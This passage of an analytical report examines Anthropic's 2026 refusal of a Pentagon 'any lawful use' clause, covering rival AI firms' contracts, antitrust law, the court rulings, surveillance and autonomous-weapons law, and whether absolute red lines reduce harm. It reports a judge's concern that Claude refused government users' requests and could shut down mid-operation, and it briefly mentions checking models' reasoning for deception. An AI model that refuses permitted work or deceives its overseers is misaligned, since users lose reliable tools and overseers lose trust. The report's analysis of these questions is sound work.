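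A shared red line is harder to hold when there are more suppliers. If a developer has three rivals and each is independently 80 per cent likely to refuse, the chance that all three refuse is only 51 per cent. In February 2026 a refusal by every developer was already impossible, because xAI had accepted before the letter appeared. Even if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all refused, the Pentagon would still have had xAI's Grok.

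Altman's memo looked like the assurance the signatories wanted, but he was already discussing a contract with Michael. In his defence, he said he had obtained the limits he promised, and he asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Fortune (2026) reported that he also opposed the designation. Some of his staff were unconvinced. Leo Gao, who works on AI alignment at OpenAI, publicly accused the company of accepting "all lawful purposes" and adding "window dressing".

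*Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that within days Altman had conceded that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and was renegotiating it. The renegotiation produced the stronger language on surveillance and purchased data. The timing suggests that the criticism helped, though Altman may have had other reasons to reopen the text. If the criticism did help, Anthropic's refusal led to a restriction at OpenAI, even though Anthropic lost the work, because it gave OpenAI's employees and customers a standard to hold the company to. Google, whose workers had asked for similar limits, signed in May, but outsiders can't tell whether it listened to them without the text of its contract.

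### Whether developers may agree to refuse

Developers could try to solve the problem by promising one another to reject the clause, but that promise could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint refusal to sell except on certain terms can count as such an agreement.

Good intentions are not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 1990 it ruled against a group of trial lawyers in Washington who had stopped taking new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers argued that their clients would be represented better if the pay were higher, but the Court treated the boycott as price-fixing.

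Unlike the trial lawyers, developers who made a pact against mass surveillance would be giving up sales rather than demanding more money. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county who were seeking civil rights, and it later distinguished the trial lawyers' case partly because the lawyers stood to profit. AI developers would fall between the two, because they would be competitors setting terms for a customer, but over a moral question, so it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

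Developers have safer ways to cooperate. Each can decide on its own to refuse and announce its decision, and the law generally protects companies that jointly ask Congress or an agency to adopt a rule. Employees who sign an open letter do not commit their employers. Altman's request that the Pentagon offer everyone the same terms was also very different from a private promise to Amodei to hold out.

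A pact also raises a democratic objection. Hegseth complained that one company was claiming a veto over the military. If all the capable companies agreed on the same veto, the government could not avoid it by switching to a competitor, whether the rule was good or bad.

### What refusing did to Anthropic's business

The direct loss was small, since the Pentagon contract was worth at most about $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), so the contract would have supplied at most about 0.15 per cent of it.

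Anthropic also lost some business with defence contractors. Ten start-ups backed by one investor, J2 Ventures, stopped using Claude and began to replace it, but only for defence work, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. The investor said the companies were being strict about the requirements of their defence contracts, so the designation is the obvious cause.

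Consumer demand for Claude, by contrast, rose. Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's store on 28 February, the day after the designation, according to an article republished by LightSource, and Fortune (2026) also reported a surge in downloads. The dispute very probably caused part of this rise, because it put Anthropic at the top of the news that week. It is harder to know how many new users admired the refusal and how many had simply heard of Claude for the first time. Free downloads also bring in no money by themselves.

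Anthropic's revenue grew sharply after the designation, but this is weak evidence that its refusal helped the business. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. About $11.6 billion of the 2026 total came in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the designation, when revenue grew by 144 per cent. Most of the revenue depended on how much customers used the models, and by September more than 1,900 customers had each spent at least $1 million in a year. Businesses were buying a great deal of AI for writing code and other work, and they would probably have done so without any dispute over surveillance.

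The slowdown that followed is also poor evidence against the refusal. Growth fell to 47 per cent in the third quarter, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. The company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing, and also cited $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. In June the Commerce Department also imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, and the company disabled both models for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Any harm from that episode would be easy to mistake for harm from the Pentagon dispute.

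Anthropic gave customers and investors different assessments of how the designation would affect its business. In March, when it was reassuring customers, it insisted that the effect would be small, Semafor reported. Its prospectus for investors warned of possible "material revenue losses" and said that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In a prospectus, a company has a legal incentive to list everything that could go wrong. Neither statement measures an actual loss, and comparing Anthropic's sales to defence contractors with its sales to similar firms that do no government work would give a better estimate.

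The effect on hiring is even less clear. Support from engineers at Google and OpenAI makes it plausible that the refusal helped Anthropic recruit, but engineers who signed a letter would not necessarily apply for a job there. There also seem to be no public figures on applications or departures that would show whether the refusal helped.

Anthropic grew very fast despite whatever the dispute cost it. But a start-up that sells mainly to the military could lose most of its income by setting the same red line, and would have far less money to challenge the government in court.

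## Courts, legislation and procurement rules

A public rule can end a deadlock when neither side can concede. Suppose a builder refuses to put up flats without a fire escape, and her client refuses to let any builder dictate the design. If the building code requires a fire escape, the client can add one to comply with the code rather than to give in to the builder, and the builder can start work.

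If a statute banned the two uses Anthropic forbids, the Pentagon could keep its all-lawful-purposes clause and Anthropic could sign it, because neither use would be lawful. In the bargaining example, which uses invented figures, a developer that rules out unrestricted use and a state that rules out any limit make no deal and gain nothing. If a statute outlaws the disputed purpose, "any lawful use" means the same as restricted use, so the two can agree on a price of 50 and gain 30 each.

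With a statutory limit, the developer would also not have to monitor compliance itself. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, but an inspector general or a congressional committee can demand records. Because a statute binds the government whichever supplier it uses, a rival could not win the contract by agreeing to the prohibited use.

Public rules can also help the government. If every federal contract had to permit any lawful use, a developer that refused this term would lose all its federal business at once. Courts then decide how much more the developer may lose for refusing.

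### Judge Lin's ruling in California

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered three government actions: President Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth's post forbidding military contractors any commercial activity with the company, and the formal designation. The designation rested on section 3252 of the US military code, which lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers that might help an adversary sabotage its most sensitive systems. On 27 August 2026, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

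In her First Amendment analysis, the judge asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the penalties. The government's whole justification for the designation was in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government then had to show that it would have treated a company that refused quietly the same way, and Lin found that it had not shown this. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years without recording any supply-chain concerns, and had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance. Government lawyers said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as an admission that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties by accepting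 the clause.

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking away certain rights without due process. Lin held that officials must give a company their reasons and let it respond before they label it a security risk and end its right to compete for federal work, unless the matter is urgent. Anthropic learned the reasons only after it sued.

Earlier notice might have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The company has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Michael repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March but left it out of another a week later.

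Lin also thought that section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon had broken its own regulations, which call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her remedy did not stop the Pentagon from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

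Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with the ruling that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when the supplier of an essential tool keeps control over some of its lawful uses.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to such exclusions go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so two courts judged nearly the same events under different laws. The 2018 act is broader in one respect, because it refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use, while Section 3252 refers to sabotage by "an adversary".

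On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. The dispute over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

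Katsas rejected the due-process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons, then given it a fair chance to object. The 2018 act lets an agency act first and give notice later when there is an urgent national security need. The Pentagon reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it in early June, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026).

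Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints Katsas's answer to the free-speech claim. He agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still awarded it a $200 million agreement. Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and the talks continued. The Pentagon acted only after Amodei refused the clause. Katsas thought that even Hegseth's insulting post was mainly about the contract.

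Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 act as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or manipulate it in similar ways. According to Constantin, she said the act's history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. Because she thought the act did not authorise the exclusion, she did not need to decide whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech.

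Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by the full court, arguing that the majority had let the Pentagon act without any process beforehand and had overlooked plain evidence of retaliation. The petition was still pending in late November. Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast, and a rehearing might not change the result.

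### Which judge had the better argument

On free speech, the dates do not show whether the penalty was a response to Anthropic's final refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February, the day before the penalty, was both. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days before the statement and had said that Anthropic could avoid it by accepting the clause, which supports Katsas's view. Michael's memo supports Lin's view, although it also lists Anthropic's contract terms among the reasons for the growing risk.

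The government probably had both motives, in which case two careful judges could disagree on the same record just because they assigned the burden of proof differently. Lin required the government to show that it would have acted without the public criticism, whereas Katsas required Anthropic to show that its speech had caused the exclusion.

Henderson's reading of the 2018 act is more convincing than the majority's. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts: sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. These have little in common with training a model to decline some requests, telling the customer and letting the customer test the model first. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" instead of copying the older reference to an adversary, but that phrase describes who might commit the act and does not widen the act itself.

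Katsas's practical concern is still serious. No test can cover every prompt, and people could die if a model refuses an order during an attack. But any supplier that trains its model to refuse some requests creates the same risk. Signing the all-lawful-purposes clause would not have removed it, because the clause changes what the customer may do but not how the model is trained. Excluding Anthropic for refusing the clause was therefore a poor remedy for the danger Katsas described.

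### What a refusal now costs

The rulings reduced some of the penalties for refusing and confirmed others.

| Consequence for a developer that refuses | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon stops buying its model | Both courts allow this |
| The Pentagon bars it from covered defence contracts and subcontracts | Lin struck down the bar under section 3252, but the D.C. Circuit upheld it under the 2018 act, so it still applies |
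| The president orders every agency to stop using its model | Lin blocked this |
| The Pentagon tells its contractors to stop all business with the developer | Lin blocked this, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it |

Lin's ruling for Anthropic therefore could not lift the Pentagon's ban by itself, as Deutscher (2026) pointed out in August in *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models*. It did remove the most dangerous penalties, which threatened Anthropic's business with every customer that also sells to the military. A large developer can survive the loss of defence work more easily than the loss of all those customers. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company to express fear or doubt about working with it.

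Some of that fear will outlast her ruling. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. That advice goes further than the government's own account of section 3252. According to *ICYMI*, a note by the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department told Lin's court that the designation under that section did not stop contractors from using Claude on other work, or even from using it under an ordinary licence to write software for a defence system. But a contractor that depends on the Pentagon may not want to test the limits of the designation.

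CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain. CCIA, a trade association, supported Anthropic in the case and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the point is sound. Before 2026, a developer that turned down a contract term could expect to lose the contract. Now the Pentagon may also exclude it from other firms' defence work.

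The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also shifts the risk from public criticism to refusing contract terms. A developer can be excluded for refusing a term the Pentagon calls essential, even if it never speaks in public, but it can safely publish essays against autonomous weapons if it signs. This penalty makes bluffing riskier and may lead a developer with only a strong preference to give in. A developer with a protected value would still refuse, but on worse terms and with fewer other customers.

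### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the main American rule on autonomous weapons, and it does not ban them. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

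Under the 2023 version, most new weapons of this kind need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who approve development. Some systems are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a ship against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

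The directive sets up a review process that a weapon can pass, but Anthropic's red line ruled out any fully autonomous weapon that relied on current models, whatever the reviewers thought of it. An official could therefore follow every step of the directive and still want a use that Anthropic refused.

The Pentagon's leaders can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires them to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. These provisions help Congress notice a problem but do not forbid any weapon.

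Turning the directive into a statute would make it more durable and let the Pentagon accept the limit as law rather than as a supplier's condition. It would satisfy Anthropic only if Congress also decided how much human judgement is enough, or how reliable a model must be. Those standards would have to cover weapons that nobody has yet built, so a fixed rule could be too loose for some and needlessly strict for others. Congress could deal with this by banning full autonomy for a few years at a time, so that it had to review the evidence before each renewal.

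### Surveillance law and purchased data

The Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a special court's approval before the government wiretaps a suspected foreign agent inside the United States. Executive orders and Pentagon manuals also restrict what defence intelligence agencies may collect about Americans. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, could point to all of these rules when he called mass surveillance of Americans illegal.

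Legal limits on government surveillance cover much less when the government buys the data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a long record of a customer's movements. The case concerned compelled disclosure, but data brokers willingly sell location data from weather and gaming apps, and government lawyers have argued that agencies can buy it like any other customer. A 1986 privacy law leaves a similar gap because it restricts what phone and internet companies may disclose to the government but generally does not cover brokers that obtain data elsewhere and resell it.

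The Pentagon has used this gap. In January 2021 its Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought commercial phone-location data, some of it from phones in the United States, and that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant. The agency said its staff needed special permission to search the American records and had received it five times in two and a half years.

That figure supports both sides. It suggests that the agency restrained itself without a statute or a supplier's ban. But the restraint came from an internal rule, and searches were rare when people had to do most of the analysis, whereas an AI model could search the same records thousands of times a day.

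Judge Lin's order describes emails in which Anthropic also warned Michael that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". An analyst could ask a lawful question about one suspect, and a model working by itself might compile records on the suspect's neighbours, doctor and church to answer it. A law that depends on what the analyst intended would handle such a case poorly.

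In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. It lapsed when that Congress ended without a Senate vote. If it had become law, an all-lawful-purposes clause would have excluded much of the use that Amodei described in February 2026, and the two sides would have had less to disagree about.

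### Procurement terms that require consent

Hegseth's "any lawful use" memo moved policy in the other direction, under a heading favoring "Hard-Nosed Realism" over "Utopian Idealism". The memo binds the officials who write the Pentagon's AI contracts. Developers can refuse the "any lawful use" term, but then they cannot sell to the Pentagon unless Hegseth makes an exception. A later secretary could withdraw the memo as quickly as Hegseth issued it.

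In June, Constantin reports, a presidential memo barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model the armed forces depend on without the government's prior approval. This rule addresses the danger Katsas described, and does so far more directly than excluding a company. It would apply equally to every supplier and leave a developer free to state its limits before signing. Both supply-chain laws allow an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin found no sign in the record that the Pentagon had considered any such measures, and the June memo suggests that at least one was available.

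The June rule may also affect OpenAI, which kept full discretion over its safeguards and said it would update them as it learned more. If the government treats a stricter classifier as a modification that degrades the model, OpenAI would need permission to enforce its own red lines.

### Whether elected bodies should set the limits

The usual democratic argument for letting the government decide is that voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not the chief executive of Anthropic. Officials also see intelligence that suppliers do not, and they must answer for failed operations. A company allowed to attach moral conditions to military work could attach bad ones. If a developer refused to let its model help defend a particular ally, many people who admire Anthropic's two red lines would want the government to overrule the developer.

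Katsas gave a version of this argument. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. But both officials belong to the executive branch, which wants to use the technology. Someone who thinks elected bodies should set limits on surveillance would normally want Congress to set them, because a limit the executive can waive for itself does little to restrain it. Hegseth's memo was one appointed official's decision and did not go through Congress.

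Anthropic replies that the law has not caught up with AI. The history of data purchases supports this claim. Officials told Congress about the practice in 2021 and a majority of the House voted to restrict it in 2024, but Amodei still described it as legal in 2026. Over the same period, AI models went from writing clumsy paragraphs to analysing large data sets by themselves.

A supporter of the Pentagon could answer that Congress may have left the gap open on purpose. Almost half of the House voted against the bill, and some opponents thought it would deprive police and intelligence agencies of information that foreign governments could still buy. An outsider can't easily tell whether a legislature is slow or has quietly decided not to act, and a company that treats every gap it dislikes as a delay will always find a reason to overrule the legislature.

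The reply is weaker for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wrote its rule in 2012, long before modern AI models existed, and updated it in 2023. Anthropic's main objection to this use was that its own product was not reliable enough. A manufacturer is usually the first to know about a defect, and it can refuse to sell a product for a use the product would handle badly without waiting for Congress to vote.

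Both sides also tend to confuse declining to take part with making a law. Anthropic's refusal did not prevent the government from buying data, searching it with another model or asking Congress for more power. Governments can also avoid a supplier's conditions by running a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone may download. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government that holds a model's weights can use the model on its own terms. When it does, only public law protects the people whose data it analyzes.

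Developers outside the United States face a similar gap. The European Union's AI Act exempts AI that serves only the armed forces or national security, as Constantin notes, so a European developer that objected to a military use would have to rely on its contract.

A statutory ban would be hard to enforce through private lawsuits. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that a group of lawyers and journalists could not challenge a surveillance law because they could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. People whose movements a secret system has analysed would face the same difficulty. The ban would therefore need inspectors with access to the system's logs, and regular reports to Congress on what they found.

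A developer could meet much of the democratic objection by promising to reconsider its red line once Congress has voted on a specific rule for the use it refuses. Anthropic could probably make that promise about autonomous weapons, where its objection depends on evidence. It would find the promise harder to make about mass surveillance. If Amodei meant what he said about democratic values, Anthropic would remain unwilling to take part even if Congress made such surveillance legal.

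## When absolute lines make AI use safer and when they do not

Until Congress votes on such a rule, a developer has to set its own limits. It can rule out a use in advance or weigh the benefits and harms of each contract as it comes up. Google took the first approach in 2018, when it published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It withdrew the list in 2025 and promised instead to assess whether "the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks", according to Google's *Responsible AI*.

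### The case for an absolute line

A customer can get a developer to accept a large increase in harm by asking for small changes one at a time. Suppose a developer would give up a contract rather than accept five extra units of harm, and the customer asks for ten changes that each add one unit. Each change looks tolerable, so the developer agrees to all ten and ends up with twice the harm it would have refused in a single request. A developer that ruled out the tenth change at the start will notice when the customer asks for it.

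Google's military work grew in steps. The Next Web lists a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022, the removal of the ban on weapons in February 2025, the launch of the Gemini-powered GenAI.mil platform that December, and access to classified networks in April 2026. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil had 80,000 daily users at its launch and 1.5 million six months later. A supplier with that many users in one department would find it hard to withdraw over the next request. But gradual growth doesn't prove that anyone at Google failed to see where it was leading. The company's leaders gave reasons in 2025 for changing the whole policy, and they may simply have changed their minds.

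A developer that weighs each case also has to trust its own judgement when a lot of money depends on the answer. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google's AI laboratory over its Pentagon contract, argues that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later (Turner, 2026). Similarly, a man who has given up drinking refuses even one glass, which would do him little harm, because he doesn't trust his judgement about a second.

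Weighing benefits against harms also requires facts that a supplier often lacks. Turner points out that Google cannot do this for uses it never hears about, and that no official will tell Google that Gemini helped in a bombing. Google can at least check its contract to see which uses it has agreed to.

A fixed line helps other people plan. A commander who knows that one model is off limits for a task can buy another, but a developer that decides case by case may surprise him. Engineers also want to know what they are building. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a Google DeepMind researcher complained that their own work improving the company's models might now help harm people without enough oversight.

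A reputation for holding firm can discourage later demands, but only if the developer does hold firm. In 2018 several of Google's AI leaders, including Demis Hassabis and Jeff Dean, signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. They were still at Google after the company signed its classified contract in April 2026. Turner argues that signatories who stay and say nothing teach every counterpart to discount their next promise. A signatory could reply that selling a general-purpose model is different from supporting a weapon. Turner answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". Dean had left by August, though nothing public connects his departure with the contract.

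### The case against an absolute line

An absolute line applies no matter how much harm a particular refusal causes or prevents. A pharmacist who never hands out medicine without a prescription will stop many people from misusing drugs, but she will also refuse an inhaler to a child who is struggling to breathe. A developer that refused to support any weapon able to fire by itself would have to refuse systems that automatically shoot down incoming missiles.

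Jonathan Baron thinks that most protected values are moral rules of this kind, and that people keep them absolute because they have not thought hard about cases where the rule leads to bad results. He considers such values harmful in politics, especially when people impose them on others who do not share them. He proposes teaching people to reflect in ways that would lead them to question their values.

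When Baron and Leshner interviewed students, the students withdrew only about a tenth of their absolute answers, which suggests that reflection has a limited effect. Reflection is also less reliable when someone else chooses the examples. In a negotiation, the hard cases come from the side that wants an exception. Emil Michael asked Anthropic about drone swarms and hypersonic missiles, and had no reason to ask about an analyst who wants protesters' home addresses. His examples were still useful because they showed what was wrong with a ban on missile defence, which Anthropic agreed to drop. A developer can follow Baron's advice before talks begin by looking for cases where its line would do harm and writing exceptions for them. It can then refuse to add more under pressure.

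The cognitive scientist Steven Sloman makes a related criticism in *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*. He argues that sacred values attract people because they let people skip trade-offs, often the hardest part of a decision, and feel virtuous for doing so. He describes an experiment by the political scientist Morgan Marietta in which students read either absolutist arguments or arguments about consequences on issues such as gun ownership and the death penalty. The absolutist arguments did not change the students' opinions but made the students more likely to call the issue too important for normal democratic politics. Sloman admits to the same tendency. He wants governments to require that all new cars be electric, and he would rather not put the question to voters.

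Sloman thinks a good citizen needs some sacred values, but his book *The Cost of Conviction* argues that people use them too often. He recommends discussing consequences instead, because opponents often want the same ones. This would have helped Anthropic and the Pentagon only up to a point. Both already said they did not want mass surveillance of Americans. To go further, they would have had to compare the effects of secret Pentagon searches that Anthropic cannot observe.

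Refusing a contract can also end cooperation that would have made the permitted uses safer. Amodei had offered joint research on the reliability of autonomous weapons, which is hard to do with a department that has blacklisted the company. Researchers look for signs of deception in a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Turner worries that secure military data centres used for classified work will not by default have staff trained to do this. A supplier that keeps the contract can offer to train staff.

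### A break-even test

Whether a refusal reduces harm depends largely on what the customer does next. Let h be the expected harm if the developer stays and accepts weaker terms. Let H be the expected harm if the customer uses a substitute, and r the chance that it finds one. If the developer refuses, the average harm from the use is rH, because without a substitute the use does not happen. The developer also loses safety cooperation, which adds harm b, but it deters later demands, which prevents harm d. Refusing therefore lowers harm when rH + b − d is less than h, or:

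rH + b < h + d

With the invented figures h = 6, H = 10, b = 1 and d = 2, the condition becomes 10r + 1 < 8, so refusing lowers harm if the chance of substitution is below 70 per cent. The table shows what happens when one figure changes.

| Change | Condition | Refusing lowers harm if the chance of substitution is |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10r + 1 < 8 | Below 70% |
| The substitute does no more harm than staying would (H = 6) | 6r + 1 < 8 | Anything, even 100% |
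| The developer loses more safety cooperation (b = 4) | 10r + 4 < 8 | Below 40% |
| The refusal deters nobody (d = 0) | 10r + 1 < 6 | Below 50% |
| The refusal leads to worse demands on others (d = −2) | 10r + 1 < 4 | Below 30% |

A refusal could well make later demands worse. After the Pentagon punished Anthropic, Google could argue that refusing the same clause would expose it to serious legal and business risks, as Nolan noted. Google then accepted terms that legal experts thought weaker than OpenAI's. But OpenAI strengthened its terms after the criticism that followed Anthropic's refusal. The two cases point in opposite directions, so even the sign of d is uncertain.

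A developer might still not want to rely on the test, because wanting the contract could lead it to underestimate the harm of staying. Suppose the true figures are those in the first row, but the developer persuades itself that staying would cause a harm of only 3. It will then refuse only if the chance of substitution is below 40 per cent. If the chance is really 50 per cent, the developer stays and causes a harm of 6, when refusing would have caused 4. An absolute line would have prevented this mistake. But if the chance is 90 per cent, refusing because of an absolute line causes a harm of 8, when staying would have caused 6. Whether the test or the absolute line does better over many contracts depends on how often the developer underestimates the harm of staying and how often a substitute is readily available.

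Once rivals had signed with the Pentagon, the chance that one would replace Anthropic was close to 100 per cent, so Anthropic's refusal reduced harm only if H + b was less than h + d. OpenAI's terms, with the March additions, protected purchased data about Americans better than anything the Pentagon is known to have offered Anthropic, which suggests that H may have been smaller than h. Google's weaker terms suggest the opposite, and an official who can choose between suppliers can choose the more permissive one. Nobody outside the Pentagon has the facts needed to estimate these quantities.

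Refusing can also reduce harm by delaying the use. If harm builds up evenly over a two-year contract and the customer needs seven months to switch, H falls from 10 to about 7.1. With the other original figures unchanged, refusing would then lower harm unless the probability of substitution was above 99 per cent. Delay prevents more harm for some uses than for others. A weapon cannot injure anyone before it arrives, but an agency that gets its search tool seven months late can still search the records it bought in the meantime.

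Some people would refuse regardless of the figures. A doctor may decline to attend an execution that will go ahead without her, because she thinks it wrong to take part. The test can show whether her refusal is likely to prevent any harm, but not that she is wrong to refuse.

### Three other disputes

Three other disputes suggest when a red line changes what happens. For each, it helps to ask whether the line was narrow, whether anyone could check that it was being kept, whether the other side could avoid the line by using a substitute, and who else backed it.

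| | Google's 2018 ban on AI for weapons | Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians | Governments' demand that Grok stop making sexualised images of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow? | Partly, since it was unclear how it applied to general-purpose models | The rule was broad, but Microsoft cut off only certain services | Yes |
| Checkable? | Hardly, in classified work | Only with help from leaks | Yes, by anyone with an account |
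| Hard to get round? | No | No | Partly |
| Backed by others? | By staff, but not by all rival suppliers | By staff and campaigners, but apparently not by rival suppliers | By several governments, with legal powers |
| What happened to the use? | Other contractors took it on | It probably moved to another supplier | xAI restricted it, with gaps |

#### Google and weapons

Google's 2018 promise was less absolute than its reputation. The company listed four kinds of AI it would not design or deploy. The first was technology likely to cause overall harm, but Google could proceed if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The weapons ban had no such exception and covered technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and said it would keep working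 with armed forces on projects including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

The promise cost Google business. The company let its Project Maven contract lapse and, by Turner's account, dropped a bid for another contract worth $10 billion. But Google's withdrawal did not stop Maven. Other contractors continued the work, and the Pentagon later used Claude in it through Palantir.

The wording of Google's ban would have been difficult to apply to a model like Gemini, whose principal purpose is not to injure anyone. Google's lawyers could have argued that the ban still allowed a general military contract, and critics could have answered that "implementation" covered any deployment in a weapon. The question never came up, because Google had removed the ban by then. Google explained in 2025 that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it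 and that democracies should win. These are reasons for a democracy to have good AI, but they do not explain why a supplier could not keep a narrower ban and sell AI for other uses.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". According to Nolan, the contract states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts said that this wording did not bind the Pentagon. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quoted a statement that repeated Google's commitment to the "consensus" against both uses. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI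 kept control of its own.

More than 600 employees had asked Google to turn down all classified work, because otherwise such uses might happen without their knowledge. A broader line like theirs can be easier to check, since anyone at Google could find out whether the company had classified contracts. But a ban on all of them would also have ruled out missile defence and translation. The employees had less influence than the staff who forced Google out of Maven. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, blamed layoffs and the company's closure of many internal mailing lists. Resignations have not changed the policy either. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, quit in October over the company's military contracts with the United States and Israel, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

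Google's newer approach of weighing each case has still led it to refuse some work. In February 2026 the company pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. This approach can evidently work when the use is obvious from the project's description, but it works much less well for a general-purpose model on a network that the supplier cannot see.

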